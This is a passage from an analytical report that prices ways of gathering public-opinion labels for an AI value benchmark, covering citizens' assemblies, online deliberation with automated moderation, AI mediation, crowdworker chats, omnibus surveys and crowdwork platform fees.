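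Delay also costs money. The gender equality assembly lost about six months to the pandemic, and it spent the most on staff pay of the three Irish assemblies in the table, even though its members served the fewest hours. Its chair noted that meeting online saved a considerable amount on hotels and travel. The accounts are consistent with that, since costs other than pay came to €737,000, against just over €1 million for the drugs assembly. But the longer timetable seems to have used up much of the saving.

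The 2016–2018 assembly cost the least per hour of the three. It gave members only travel expenses and a contribution towards childcare, whereas parliament's resolution for the gender equality assembly provided for a nominal stipend for each weekend. Paying 99 people £75 a day for 12 weekends would have cost about £178,000 ($240,000), which would have added only $18 to the $220 cost per participant-hour. The assembly's length probably did more to lower its hourly cost, because one round of recruitment and one secretariat covered about 135 hours of meetings, compared with 54 and 68 hours at the other two.

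The table shows no per-person discount for larger assemblies. Those with about 100 members have some of the highest prices per hour, and those with about 25 have some of the lowest. National and regional bodies bring people from further away and tend to have more ambitious programmes. Burnaby, with only 40 members, posted 26,000 invitations and supported parallel discussions in several languages. Its organisers later advised others to scale back "production value". The price seems to depend more on what the commissioning body wants from the event than on the number of members.

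### What a benchmark would not need to buy

These totals somewhat overstate what a benchmark would cost, because assemblies have to persuade a government and the public to take their conclusions seriously. The drugs assembly livestreamed its public sessions with sign-language interpretation and took in almost 800 submissions. It also hired an electoral specialist to oversee the ballots, as well as communications firms. A benchmark could do without nearly all of this.

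Assemblies also spend time deciding what to vote on. The gender equality assembly cut more than 500 recommendations to 45, with legal experts helping to word the constitutional ones. Its members spent the final weekend (12 hours) agreeing the remaining ballot questions and voting, after settling other ballot papers during parts of two earlier meetings. Altogether, this took between a fifth and a third of the assembly's time. Benchmark participants would still have to vote, but the chat-history item would already be written.

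The Irish accounts are not detailed enough to price these activities, but they allow a rough test. If a benchmark needed none of the paid staff, the remaining costs would still be €137 ($197) per participant-hour for the gender equality assembly and €152 ($187) for the drugs assembly, more than two and a half times the worked budget's $72. Some of that money went on publicity, so the true gap is smaller, but a benchmark would need some of the staff to recruit participants and organise the sessions.

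Some of the spending on legitimacy is also worth keeping. A designer who presents the answers as the public's considered judgment needs a representative group and an independent check on the briefing materials, for much the same reasons a parliament does. The smaller assemblies are therefore a better guide to price than the national ones, provided the designer adds back any salaries missing from the smaller assemblies' budgets.

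### Choosing the divisor

Dividing an assembly's cost by its number of recommendations can understate the cost of a deliberated verdict, as in the earlier example of 40 recommendations from four discussions. For the gender equality assembly, the cost per question depends heavily on what is counted as a question. Its ballot had eight blocks of questions on different subjects, and many of the numbered questions had several parts, each with its own vote.

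| Divisor | Number | Cost per unit | Participant-hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject blocks | 8 | €188,000 | 671 |
| Recommendations | 45 | €33,400 | 119 |
| Numbered ballot questions | 49 | €30,600 | 110 |
| Separate votes | 85 | €17,700 | 63 |

Every row covers the same spending and the same meetings. Splitting each question into twice as many parts would have halved the cost per vote without any extra deliberation.

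The timetable suggests that 85 is too high a count. Members agreed the wording of 35 of the 49 ballot questions during the last weekend, and those questions contained 58 votes. Even if members had spent all 12 hours on them, each vote would have had about 12 minutes. Members had learned about the broader subjects at earlier meetings, and according to the Citizens' Assembly's *17th 18th April 2021* they had commented on some of the drafts in a survey beforehand. But 12 minutes is less separate discussion than the half-hour per item in the worked budget.

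The results also reflect how the assembly chose its questions. In 71 of the 85 votes, at least 90% of members were on the same side. The chair considered broad agreement inevitable because the ballot contained the members' own top priorities. A benchmark includes items because people disagree about them, and these probably need more discussion than proposals already selected for popularity. In Catalonia, members ran short of time for the controversial recommendations, and the organisers described constant pressure to push such issues aside. Setting them aside also makes it easier to agree on a long list.

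The drugs assembly had more discussion per recommendation. Its tables held almost 250 hours of discussion in total. With about 12 tables, each member would have had about 21 hours, or 35 minutes per recommendation if they had divided the time evenly. The final stage was much more compressed, with members finishing the wording and voting on all six ballot papers in a single weekend, according to the Citizens' Assembly's programme.

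One of those ballot papers covered possession of drugs for personal use, and the Citizens' Assembly's results list six votes on it. Members first voted on whether to keep the current law and whether one approach should cover all drugs. They then ranked the options for cannabis, for psychedelics such as psilocybin, for cocaine and for everything else. On cannabis, a health-led approach beat legalisation by 39 votes to 38. One member claimed afterwards that more than 15 others had been confused, according to *Citizens' want to improve Irish drug policy*. If she was right, confusion could easily have decided the cannabis vote, and the result would be a weak reference answer despite the assembly's months of work on the subject.

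Scotland's first national assembly produced 60 recommendations in eight meetings. A government-led evaluation, summarised in Schmidt and Aitken's *Citizens' Assemblies*, found that the breadth of the task made learning difficult and may have hindered deliberation. Spreading the same hours over more subjects lowers the cost per recommendation, but gives members less time to think about each one.

Dividing by broad topics errs in the other direction, overstating the cost of a single item. By this measure, the drugs assembly cost €274,000 for each of its six ballot papers, and the Victoria and Saanich assembly cost CA$750,000 for its one question. Deciding whether two municipalities should merge involves taxes, services, local identity and much else. The chat-history item requires a judgment on one proposed practice, so it should need far less time.

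For a benchmark, participant-hours are the better divisor. An organiser can't increase them by splitting a recommendation into parts, and the designer can decide separately how many each item needs. At the all-in prices in the first table, the chat-history item's 40 participant-hours would cost about:

- $1,700 at the Berlin assembly's price
- $3,300 at Gibsons' price
- $5,100 at the price implied by Involve's range for assemblies
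- $7,700 at Burnaby's price
- $16,000 at the price of the Irish gender equality assembly

A small team that already has staff and a venue might come close to the worked budget's $2,870 per item. For a team without them, $3,000 to $5,000 is a safer allowance for meetings in person, and a national event with public hearings could cost several times as much. These figures all assume half an hour per item. The gender equality assembly used 119 participant-hours per recommendation and the drugs assembly about 186, so giving each benchmark item as much deliberation would take three to five times the budget at the same hourly cost.

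## Lowering the price with online groups and automated moderation

The allowance of $3,000 to $5,000 for an in-person verdict covers rooms, meals and moderators, most of which an online event can do without. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes the savings. Its authors, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, developed Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform, which the Meta forum used. Moving online removes the costs of travel, accommodation, venue and catering, along with the staff time spent arranging them. If software runs the discussion, the organiser also doesn't need to hire and train moderators. The organiser still has to recruit and pay participants, prepare the agenda and coordinate the event.

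Moderators account for $250 of the $2,150 in the worked budget for the chat-history item. Without them the item costs $1,900, a saving of only 12%. At Involve's prices, which include a venue and more expensive moderation, the saving is more than 40%.

| Part of the cost per item | Assumed inputs, with moderators | Assumed inputs, automated | Involve's prices, in person | Involve's prices, online and automated |
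|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Briefing | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Honoraria | $800 | $800 | $510 | $510 |
| Venue and catering | none | none | $380 | none |
| Moderators | $250 | none | $840 | none |
| Recruitment | $300 | $300 | $340 | $340 |
| Total | $2,150 | $1,900 | $2,870 | $1,650 |

The automated totals are slightly too low, because people still have to supervise the software. According to Gelauff and colleagues, most events on the Stanford platform have a few administrators who can intervene in a discussion, a few helpers who watch for problems, and at least one person on a helpdesk. If five such people, at $50 an hour, looked after the ten groups discussing the chat-history item, they would add $125 for the half-hour, half of what ten moderators cost. Automation saves more when many groups meet at once, because moderators for 50 groups would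 cost $1,250 per item, while the support team would probably grow much less.

Software is a minor cost. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's web page on its *Online Deliberation Platform* gives a contact address but no price. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform that has no licence fee, although somebody has to host and maintain it. The directory Democracy Technologies lists one written discussion system with a free basic version, a better version for $625, and custom versions that usually cost $2,000 to $9,500. Even a $9,500 system adds only $95 per item when 100 items are labelled.

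Online events can also be shorter, since nobody has to travel. Gelauff and colleagues suggest two-hour sessions on a single narrow question. But short sessions help little with a benchmark of many items, because each recruit answers fewer of them. If participants served two hours instead of four, the recruitment cost would rise from $300 to $600 per item, bringing the total with automated moderation to $2,200, slightly more than the original budget with moderators. To keep the saving, an organiser has to bring the same people back for several evenings.

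### How software runs a group

More than 30,000 people used the Stanford platform between 2018 and 2025. Groups ideally have 8 to 15 members, who join a video call through a web browser. The software assigns people to groups as they arrive, so that no-shows don't leave some groups much smaller than others. It plays instructions and prompts participants to introduce themselves. It then shows organiser-vetted arguments for and against each agenda item.

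All microphones start muted. A participant who wants to speak clicks a button, and if nobody else is speaking, the software opens that person's microphone for 45 seconds. Otherwise the participant joins a queue that everyone can see. Speakers who run out of time can rejoin at the end of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds to raise something urgent, such as a sound problem, and the speaker's clock stops during the interruption.

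The software also does some of a moderator's work. After 20 seconds of silence, it invites everyone to speak. It privately prompts anyone who has said nothing for a set time, usually three minutes, and some of these prompts mention the argument the group has discussed least. If a remark seems abusive, the software polls the rest of the group and sends the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do.

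Participants control the pace within limits. Any of them can call a private vote on moving to the next item, which passes if at least two people and more than half of those who respond vote in favour. The software prompts the group to move on when it has used 90% of an item's time, and again at 100%. At 120% it moves the group on automatically, except that the last item has to end on time.

A session usually lasts an hour, and participants often spend the last 15 minutes writing questions for a panel of experts. Each participant can submit a question, and the group ranks and edits the submissions before choosing two. Recorded instructions take about five more minutes. That leaves about 40 minutes for an agenda of typically three to six items, or about 7 to 13 minutes per item.

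The half-hour in the worked budget gives a group time for at most 40 full turns, or five each for eight people. That is generous compared with the Meta forum, where participants had 3.8 scheduled hours in small groups for 38 proposals, an average of six minutes per proposal, including instructions. Six minutes is enough for eight full turns, so in a group of ten, at least two people would have had no full turn on an average proposal.

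The best evidence on replacing moderators comes from a Finnish experiment. Siu and Vento report that its organisers recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000, or about one participant for every 45 people approached. The organisers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with human moderators, online with human moderators, or online with automated moderation. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. A later trial in Nepal, where participants on the platform used only audio, gave mostly the same result. Members of the Stanford team worked on both studies, so more independent tests would be useful. Peach, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, concludes from a separate test that online deliberation "holds its own" if done well, but warns that the result may not apply to ordinary video-conferencing tools.

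### The 2021 climate poll

In September 2021, the non-profit organisation Helena and Stanford used the platform for a national Deliberative Poll on climate and energy. Helena's *America in One Room* describes 962 participants who deliberated in 104 small groups for 12 hours over six days, with software moderating. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them. The participants answered 72 policy questions before and after the event, and a control group of 661 people answered the surveys without deliberating.

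Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, almost always towards stronger action on climate change. Support for capturing and storing carbon, for example, rose from 49% to 64%. In a stricter test, which compared participants with the control group, their answers changed significantly on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. The survey also asked what people would pay to reach net zero emissions. The groups had not deliberated about that, and the organisers say the answers did not change much.

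Helena gives no budget or honorarium for the poll, so its cost has to be estimated. The calculation below uses the cost formula with the worked budget's inputs:

- honoraria: 962 × 12 × $20 = $230,880
- recruitment: 962 × $30 = $28,860
- briefing: 72 × $300 = $21,600
- fixed costs: $50,000

The estimated total is about $331,000, or $4,600 per question. It leaves out the control group, the support staff and the software. Recruitment is probably the least certain figure, since $30 a person is low for a national random sample. Cheshire's contract implies a price of $675 a person, which would raise the total to about $950,000.

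The poll saved much more by meeting online than by automating moderation, and a national benchmark would too. Gelauff and colleagues count 414 hours of group sessions. Human moderators at $50 an hour would have cost $20,700, about 6% of the estimated online budget. Helena's first America in One Room, in 2019, brought 526 people to Dallas for three days. At an assumed $800 each for flights and hotels, gathering 962 people in person would have cost about $770,000, more than twice the online budget.

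The cost still depends largely on the number of participants. In a Q&A published by the Stanford Woods Institute, the organisers say that a surprisingly high response rate used up the project's resources and that they were looking for money for a follow-up survey. They seem to have expected a smaller event. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021), the briefing book that participants received, gives their number as "more than 500". If the budget allowed for 500, the other 462 would have added about $125,000 on the assumptions above, with or without moderators.

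Keeping people in an online event also takes work. NORC runs a "concierge service" that answers recruits' questions and solves practical problems, and for an earlier event it sent somebody to milk a participant's cow. Even so, the software assigned 1,262 people to at least one group during the climate poll, 31% more than the 962 in the final sample. Published samples usually include only people who completed both surveys, so an organiser may pay for many hours that yield no usable label. The loss was smaller at the 2025 forum on AI agents, where the platform recorded 535 participants, 6% more than the 503 in the published results.

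The $4,600 estimate also assumes that participants deliberated on each of the 72 questions separately, but the five hours scheduled for small groups would have allowed about four minutes per question. At the platform's usual pace of three to six agenda items an hour, they would have discussed 15 to 30 items, with several survey questions attached to each. Each agenda item would then have cost about $11,000 to $22,000. The cost is high partly because each item received 962 votes, 12 times as many as in the worked budget.

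### Mediation in writing

Written deliberation can take less of each participant's time because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system of language models named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known example. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, with reasons.
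2. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member wrote. A ranked-choice count of these predictions selects the best drafts.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, which the members rank in the same way. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

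The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. In the original experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine drafted a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Slower drafting can add to the price because participants may expect payment while they wait. If a mediator spent five minutes on each of two drafts, paying 80 people $20 an hour to wait would cost about $270.

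At the same rate, 15 minutes of participation costs $5 a person, or $400 for 80 people. If each person again serves four hours in total, recruitment adds $150 per item. With the fixed costs and briefing from the worked budget, the chat-history item would cost $1,350.

This price covers a statement written for the group, rather than participants' ratings of the original item. A group might agree, for example, that a chatbot may use past conversations provided that users can easily turn the feature off. An evaluator could compare a model's reply with that statement, but it doesn't show how many people support the original proposal. The statement also isn't a reliable guide to how opinion divides. In the experiments, the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight. To get a label comparable with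 the Meta forum's, the organiser would have to ask each participant to rate the original item after the exchange, which should take less than a minute.

### Short discussions between crowdworkers

The cheapest form of deliberation is a text chat between two crowdworkers who disagree about an item. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared this with MicroTalk, an earlier method that shows a worker one written argument for the opposing answer and asks them to reconsider. In the main task, workers read a sentence and applied five rules to decide whether it showed that a person had lived in a particular place.

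| | Discussion (Cicero) | One-shot reconsideration (MicroTalk) |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker time | 225.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Payment to a worker | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Gain in average accuracy | 16.7 percentage points | 6.8 percentage points |

A discussion paid ten times as much, took 17 times as long and produced two and a half times the gain. Each of the two workers earned $0.50, so a discussion cost $1, or about $1.30 in 2026 dollars if prices have risen by 30%. Workers also received $1 for completing a training session, which included practice in recognising good arguments. Chen and colleagues set payments to work out at about $7 an hour, well below the $12 that workers earned for MM-SCALE. They attribute much of the cost to the time workers spent waiting for their partners to reply, and think a version without live chat would be much cheaper.

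More recently, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, paid workers $20 for an hour that covered ten ratings and ten discussions, each with one or two partners. Four workers handled each set of ten items, so their pay came to $80 per set, or $8 per item. This doesn't include the person who watched a dashboard and matched the workers. At the same rate, 80 workers would cost $160 per item.

These prices are easier to apply to value questions than the gains in accuracy are. The sentences in Cicero's main task had correct answers, so the researchers could tell whether a worker who changed position had improved. Of the changes, 18% came from learning the rules and 79% from being convinced by an argument. Discussion of the chat-history item could also correct a misreading, such as missing the words "even if the user is not informed". But if one worker persuades another that convenience matters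 more than consent, there is no answer key to check whether the second worker's judgment improved or the first worker was just more persistent.

Judgment Sieve comes closer to a value question, because one of its two tasks was to rate how toxic online comments were. Each group wrote a guideline to prevent similar disagreements, rather than giving a verdict, and new workers then rated the comments using the guidelines. Disagreement fell by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of the comments, about half the reduction in the other task, judging how similar two words were. Across all the comments, the guidelines had no significant effect. Chen and Zhang conclude that deliberation is best kept for items with high disagreement, and other research suggests that it works poorly when the item itself is ambiguous.

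Guidelines could harm a value benchmark. Under one guideline from the toxicity task, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Such a rule makes ratings more consistent by holding all later raters to the view of a few workers. If the purpose is to record what the public thinks after discussion, participants should discuss each item and then rate it themselves.

The table below shows what each of these forms of deliberation would cost for the chat-history item, using the worked budget's inputs and 80 participants who each serve four hours. Fixed costs and briefing stay at $800 in every row. The third row uses the overall pace of the climate poll, which covered 72 questions in 12 hours.

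| Form of deliberation | Time per item | Participant-hours | Participants, moderators and recruitment | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video groups with moderators | 30 minutes | 40 | $1,350 | $2,150 |
| Video groups with automated moderation | 30 minutes | 40 | $1,100 | $1,900 |
| The same, at the climate poll's pace | 10 minutes | 13 | $370 | $1,170 |
| Written mediation | 15 minutes | 20 | $550 | $1,350 |
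| Chat in pairs, at Cicero's pace | 225 seconds | 5 | $140 | $940 |

With automated moderation, cutting the time per item from 30 minutes to 10 saves about $730, nearly three times the $250 saved by removing the moderators. Preparation makes up 85% of the total in the last row, so a designer who wanted a much lower price would also have to drop the briefing, and the label would then no longer be a deliberated verdict. The briefing is worth keeping even for short chats, because two minutes of reading by 80 people would add only about $53 in honoraria.

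### The objection to automation

Automation is meant to make deliberation possible where it would otherwise be too slow or expensive. Tessler and colleagues give the example of American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others affected helped write a new and widely praised formula, but the process took 20 years. A benchmark team is unlikely to wait that long, and if it can't afford moderated groups, it will probably use survey answers instead.

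DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* argues that automation can undermine deliberation, which is valuable partly because it is hard work. People practise giving reasons, listening and living with disagreement, and a process that removes the effort also removes the practice. The paper holds that almost none of this practice is lost when transcription, translation and scheduling are automated, and accepts that a machine's first summary may sometimes be worth the loss. But it argues that automating facilitation, or the work of making sense of what others think, removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation.

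By that standard, the Habermas Machine automates too much, because participants never answer each other directly and the software combines their views for them. The Stanford platform is harder to judge. It replaces the facilitator, but participants still argue with one another and decide together when they have heard enough. Gelauff and colleagues gave the software no moderator character so that people would address each other. The group therefore takes on some of the facilitator's work, which should give its members more practice. In the climate poll, 93% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, though only 73% said that members of their group had participated relatively equally.

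A benchmark designer could also reply that the budget is for labels, not for making participants better citizens. This answers only part of the objection, because DemocracyNext also suggests that decisions are more rigorous and legitimate when the process makes people use these abilities. If so, automation would make the labels worse too. In the Finnish experiment, opinions moved in much the same way with and without human moderators, which is evidence against that concern for video groups but not for written mediation or four-minute chats.

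Automation may also affect who takes part. DemocracyNext warns that introducing AI where people distrust it could undermine their trust in the whole process. In survey experiments, people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, and those with positive attitudes to AI were more willing than others. This is a particular problem for questions about AI. If people who distrust chatbots decline because software will run the discussion, the group that remains may be too favourable to the chat-history proposal. Matching the sample on age, gender and education would not correct this, so an organiser would need to ask about attitudes to AI during recruitment and compare those who attend with those who refuse.

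Having a language model write the text that people vote on also complicates the benchmark, which is supposed to test language models against human judgment. One model drafts each Habermas Machine statement and another helps select it, so a model under test might match the statement because it tends toward the same wording and compromises as the drafting model. Using participants' own ratings of a fixed item as the label mostly avoids this problem. The Stanford platform's software has less influence on the content, because it draws its prompts from arguments that people have already vetted.

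Gelauff and colleagues say they have found no online equivalent for the understanding that people develop over coffee and shared meals when they meet in person. Peach recommends considering face-to-face meetings for sensitive subjects, or where participants have particular support needs. A benchmark that covers both assisted dying and chatbot memory could use both face-to-face and online groups. At the worked budget's prices, keeping human moderators for the 20 most sensitive of 100 items would add $5,000 to a total of $190,000, if those groups also met online.

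## Pricing labels from survey respondents and crowdworkers

Survey respondents and crowdworkers answer alone, so their labels need no moderators, and nobody has to be online at the same time as anybody else. The cost is mostly payment for people's time, and one formula covers both methods:

cost per item = K × t × w × (1 + f) / (1 − x)

The marginal cost of labelling an item is K × t × w × (1 + f) / (1 − x), where K is the number of usable labels per item, t is the time in hours that one person spends on the item, w is the hourly pay, f is the platform's fee as a share of that pay, and x is the share of paid answers that the buyer discards. K × t × w is what people earn for K answers, and multiplying by 1 + f adds the fee. Dividing by 1 − x covers the discarded answers, since a buyer who expects to discard 20% has to collect 125 to keep 100. The formula excludes the fixed costs of writing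 the instructions, running a pilot and analysing the answers.

The chat-history item takes perhaps 20 seconds to read and rate. Two minutes of consent forms and instructions, spread over 30 items, add four seconds per item, and three attention checks add another two. Rounding the total up to 30 seconds allows some slack, and at $12 an hour the pay for one label is then 10 cents.

Longer items can cost far more to label. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), workers earned $16 an hour to check notes on the strength of the evidence in legal cases. Each task took 11.2 minutes on average, so it paid about $3 before fees, or 30 times the pay for a chat-history label.

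### What survey firms charge

A survey firm usually combines the terms of the formula into one price per question. The cheapest way to buy a few answers is an omnibus, a survey that several clients share. The firm recruits one sample, asks every client's questions together and charges each client only for its own. SSRS's *National Omnibus Survey* uses a probability panel, as do the omnibuses run by the research institute RAND and by NORC, which recruited for the 2021 climate poll. YouGov's *US Omnibus Surveys* use an opt-in panel. Opinium also sells an omnibus, the *US Consumer Omnibus*. All five survey American adults.

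| Provider | Adults surveyed | Price per question | Smallest purchase | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | 1,000 | $1,000, falling to $750 from the 11th question | $3,000 | $0.75–$1.00 |
| SSRS | 1,000 | $1,000, with discounts after four questions | $3,000 | Up to $1.00 |
| RAND | 2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1.00 |
| YouGov | 1,000 | $500, plus a $300 entry fee | $800 | $0.50 before the entry fee |
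| YouGov | 2,000 | $750, plus a $300 entry fee | $1,050 | $0.38 before the entry fee |
| Opinium | 2,000 | $750 | $3,750 | $0.38 |

One item answered by 1,000 people therefore costs about $1,000 from a probability panel and $500 from YouGov, but nobody can buy a single question at those prices. A designer who wanted only the chat-history item would pay NORC $3,000, because it has a three-question minimum, or YouGov $800, including the entry fee.

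Random recruitment explains much of the difference. NORC selects households at random and contacts them by post, by phone and in person, while an opt-in firm can rely on people who sign up. According to RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ*, its prices vary between panels because recruitment and incentive costs differ. A question for 1,000 young people costs $3,000, three times as much per answer as a question for adults.

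The definition of a question affects the price as much as the choice of firm. NORC and SSRS count up to four statements on the same rating scale as one question, and YouGov counts up to three. A value benchmark often uses one scale throughout. If 100 short proposals, including the chat-history item, shared a scale, they would count as 25 questions at NORC and cost $20,500 at its sliding prices, or $205 per item. At YouGov they would count as 34 questions and cost $17,300, or $173 per item. NORC's random recruitment would then add less than a fifth to YouGov's price.

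A hundred items may be too many for one omnibus survey, since SSRS recommends using an omnibus for 15 questions or fewer. Splitting the items between two NORC surveys would raise the price to $230 per item, because pricing starts again at $1,000 per question in each survey. These prices apply only to simple closed questions, so a scenario that takes a paragraph to describe would need its own quote.

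For longer items, a designer can commission a whole survey. RAND charges $19,500 for five minutes with 1,000 adults and $37,000 for ten minutes. At 20 seconds per item, the five-minute survey covers 15 items at $1,300 each. Its price works out to $234 per respondent-hour, roughly three times the $72 per participant-hour in the worked budget for deliberation. The survey is still cheaper per item because 1,000 people spending 20 seconds each adds up to less than six hours, compared with 40 participant-hours for the deliberated verdict.

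Reusing published questions avoids these charges. If a researcher spent two days choosing 100 questions and reformatting the results, at an assumed $50 an hour, this would add $8 per item. The designer would have to accept the pollsters' subjects, wording and dates. Mixing published and new questions is a reasonable compromise. If published surveys could supply 60 of the 100 items, the other 40 would fill ten NORC questions and cost $9,250 instead of $20,500. But the answers would then come from different years and samples, so a difference between two items might partly reflect when and whom the pollsters asked.

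### Dividing the items among respondents

Recruiting a person costs the same whether that person answers one item or 30. If recruitment costs r per person and each person answers s items, recruitment adds r/s to the cost of each label. The designer therefore wants each respondent to answer as many items as they can answer attentively.

No respondent can answer all of a large benchmark, though. Six hundred items at 20 seconds each would take more than three hours. Researchers usually give each respondent a random selection instead. If everyone answers 15 of the 600 items, 4,000 respondents supply 100 labels per item, and the cost of recruiting each person is spread over 15 items.

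Dividing the items can save money even when one person could answer them all. RAND's prices for 30 items with 1,000 answers each show the difference:

| Design | People | Minutes each | Total | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers all 30 items | 1,000 | 10 | $37,000 | $1,233 |
| Everyone answers a random 15 | 2,000 | 5 | $32,000 | $1,067 |

RAND's discount for a larger sample more than covers the cost of involving twice as many people. Shorter surveys are also less tiring. But fewer people answer any given pair of items, so an analyst has less evidence on whether the people who oppose the chat-history proposal also oppose, say, chatbots that give medical advice. The results for two items may also differ slightly because different people happened to receive them. Random assignment prevents this from consistently favouring one item, but doesn't remove the chance variation.

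The same arithmetic applies to crowdwork, except that the fixed cost is instructions instead of recruitment. Suppose workers earn $12 an hour, the platform adds a fee of one third, and consent and instructions take two minutes. If each rating takes 20 seconds, a label costs 62 cents when the worker rates one item and 11 cents when the worker rates 30.

A designer sometimes has good reason to pay more. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well language models summarise public opinion. Its 3,000 participants were Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific, 300 for each of ten questions, such as whether social media users should have to register under their real names. Each person wrote an opinion on only one question, so that thinking about one subject would not affect their answers on another. They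 wrote alone, so their opinions are closer to survey answers than to deliberated verdicts, despite the dataset's name.

Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary on a five-point scale and compared it with a second. They judged, for example, how well the summaries reflected their view and whether policymakers should use them.

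The paper says only that participants received fair market rates, but the formula gives a rough cost. At $16 an hour including the fee, and assuming five minutes for an opinion and ten for judging summaries:

- opinions: 300 people × 5 minutes = 25 hours, or $400 per question
- judgments: 6 people × 10 minutes = 1 hour, or $16 per summary

The ten questions would cost $4,000 and the 750 summaries $12,000, excluding the cost of discarded answers. Each question would cost 25 times as much as a summary because 50 times as many people worked on it, each for half as long.

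If consent and instructions took two of the five minutes, having the same 300 people answer all ten questions would have cost about $2,560 instead of $4,000, so using separate groups added about $1,440. Writing added more. If each person had only clicked an answer in 20 seconds, each question would have cost about $190 instead of $400. A benchmark that only needs to show how opinions divide can leave out the writing, but it then loses people's reasons.

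### Crowdwork after Mechanical Turk

Many older crowdwork prices come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Its *Pricing* page states that buyers set the pay and added a fee of 20%, or 40% when ten or more workers did the same task. The fee was at least one cent per answer, so a label that paid the worker two cents cost the buyer three. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full-time, writes that the work typically paid too little, although a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines.

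Buyers now have to use platforms with higher fees and clearer pay standards. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets minimum pay at $8 an hour (£6 in Britain) and recommends at least $12 (£9). On Connect, CloudResearch's platform, studies pay $10 an hour on average, and CloudResearch recommends at least $7.50. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* announced a standard fee of 40% from January 2025, with universities and non-profit organisations still paying 25%.

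| Platform and buyer | Fee on top of pay | Cost per hour at the lowest rate | Cost per hour at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, academic or non-profit | 33.3% | $10.67 | $16.00 |
| Prolific, company | 42.9% | $11.43 | $17.14 |
| Connect, academic or non-profit | 25% | $9.38 | $12.50 |
| Connect, company | 40% | $10.50 | $14.00 |

The lowest rate is Prolific's minimum or Connect's recommended minimum, and the usual rate is Prolific's recommendation or Connect's average.

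A budget copied from an older paper is likely to be too low. The workers in Cicero earned about $7 an hour in 2018. With Mechanical Turk's 20% fee and 30% inflation since then, an hour cost about $11 in 2026 dollars, compared with $16 for an academic buyer who follows Prolific's recommendation. A British buyer who can't reclaim VAT also pays it at 20% on Prolific's fee, which raises the academic fee from 33.3% to 40% of pay.

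Both platforms can match a sample to the national population at no extra charge, so the designer no longer has to pay more for a realistic mix of ages. The people still come from a pool of volunteers, so matching on age or sex doesn't make them a random sample.

Fair-pay rules also make a slow task more expensive than its buyer planned. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people take, rather than from the buyer's estimate. Suppose a buyer expects 30 items to take 15 minutes and offers $3, or $12 an hour. If the median is 22.5 minutes, the rate falls to $8, exactly the minimum. Restoring it to $12 would take another $1.50 per person, 50% more than planned. The buyer could discover this before the main study by running a pilot with 20 people, which would cost about $80 at the planned rate.

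### Checking the formula against two studies

The study of opinion labels in restaurant reviews, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, reports enough detail to work backwards. Thirty Prolific workers labelled 200 sentences each, which makes 6,000 labels, for about £828 including fees. Three workers labelled each sentence. If the researchers paid the academic fee, £621 of the total went to the workers. At £9 an hour that buys 69 hours, or about 41 seconds per label. Putting those values back into the formula, with no discarded answers, returns the published price per sentence:

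3 × (41.4 / 3,600) × £9 × 1.333 = £0.41

Those 41 seconds are an average over an easier task and a harder one. When workers chose from a fixed list of categories, their labels had an average agreement score of 79 out of 100. When they also had to mark the exact words that expressed the opinion, the score fell to 32. Prolific pays workers by the hour, so a low price per label can just mean that they worked quickly. The chat-history item is more like the first task, since workers only choose a number.

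The formula also accounts for the rise from $40.98 to $93.33 per 100 examples in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, where x is 23 out of 41 crowdworkers, or 56%:

$40.98 / (1 − 23/41) = $93.34

The one-cent difference comes from rounding. Workers labelled 48 examples in about an hour at £15 an hour, so 100 examples cost £31.25. At about $1.31 to the pound, that is $40.98, so the published nominal price seems to cover only pay. Prolific's academic fee would raise it to $54.64 per 100 examples, or about $124 per 100 usable ones.

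### Careless answers

Anyone building a value benchmark should expect to discard much less than the pronoun study's 56%, because carelessness explains only part of that figure. The study first excluded annotators who scored below chance on a few examples that required them to look up the original discussion. It then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Since 20 of 48 annotators remained, including local students, about eight must have failed the first test, and the other 20 were excluded despite passing it. If the study had stopped after the first step, and crowdworkers had failed at the same rate as the whole group, 100 usable examples would have cost about $49 before fees.

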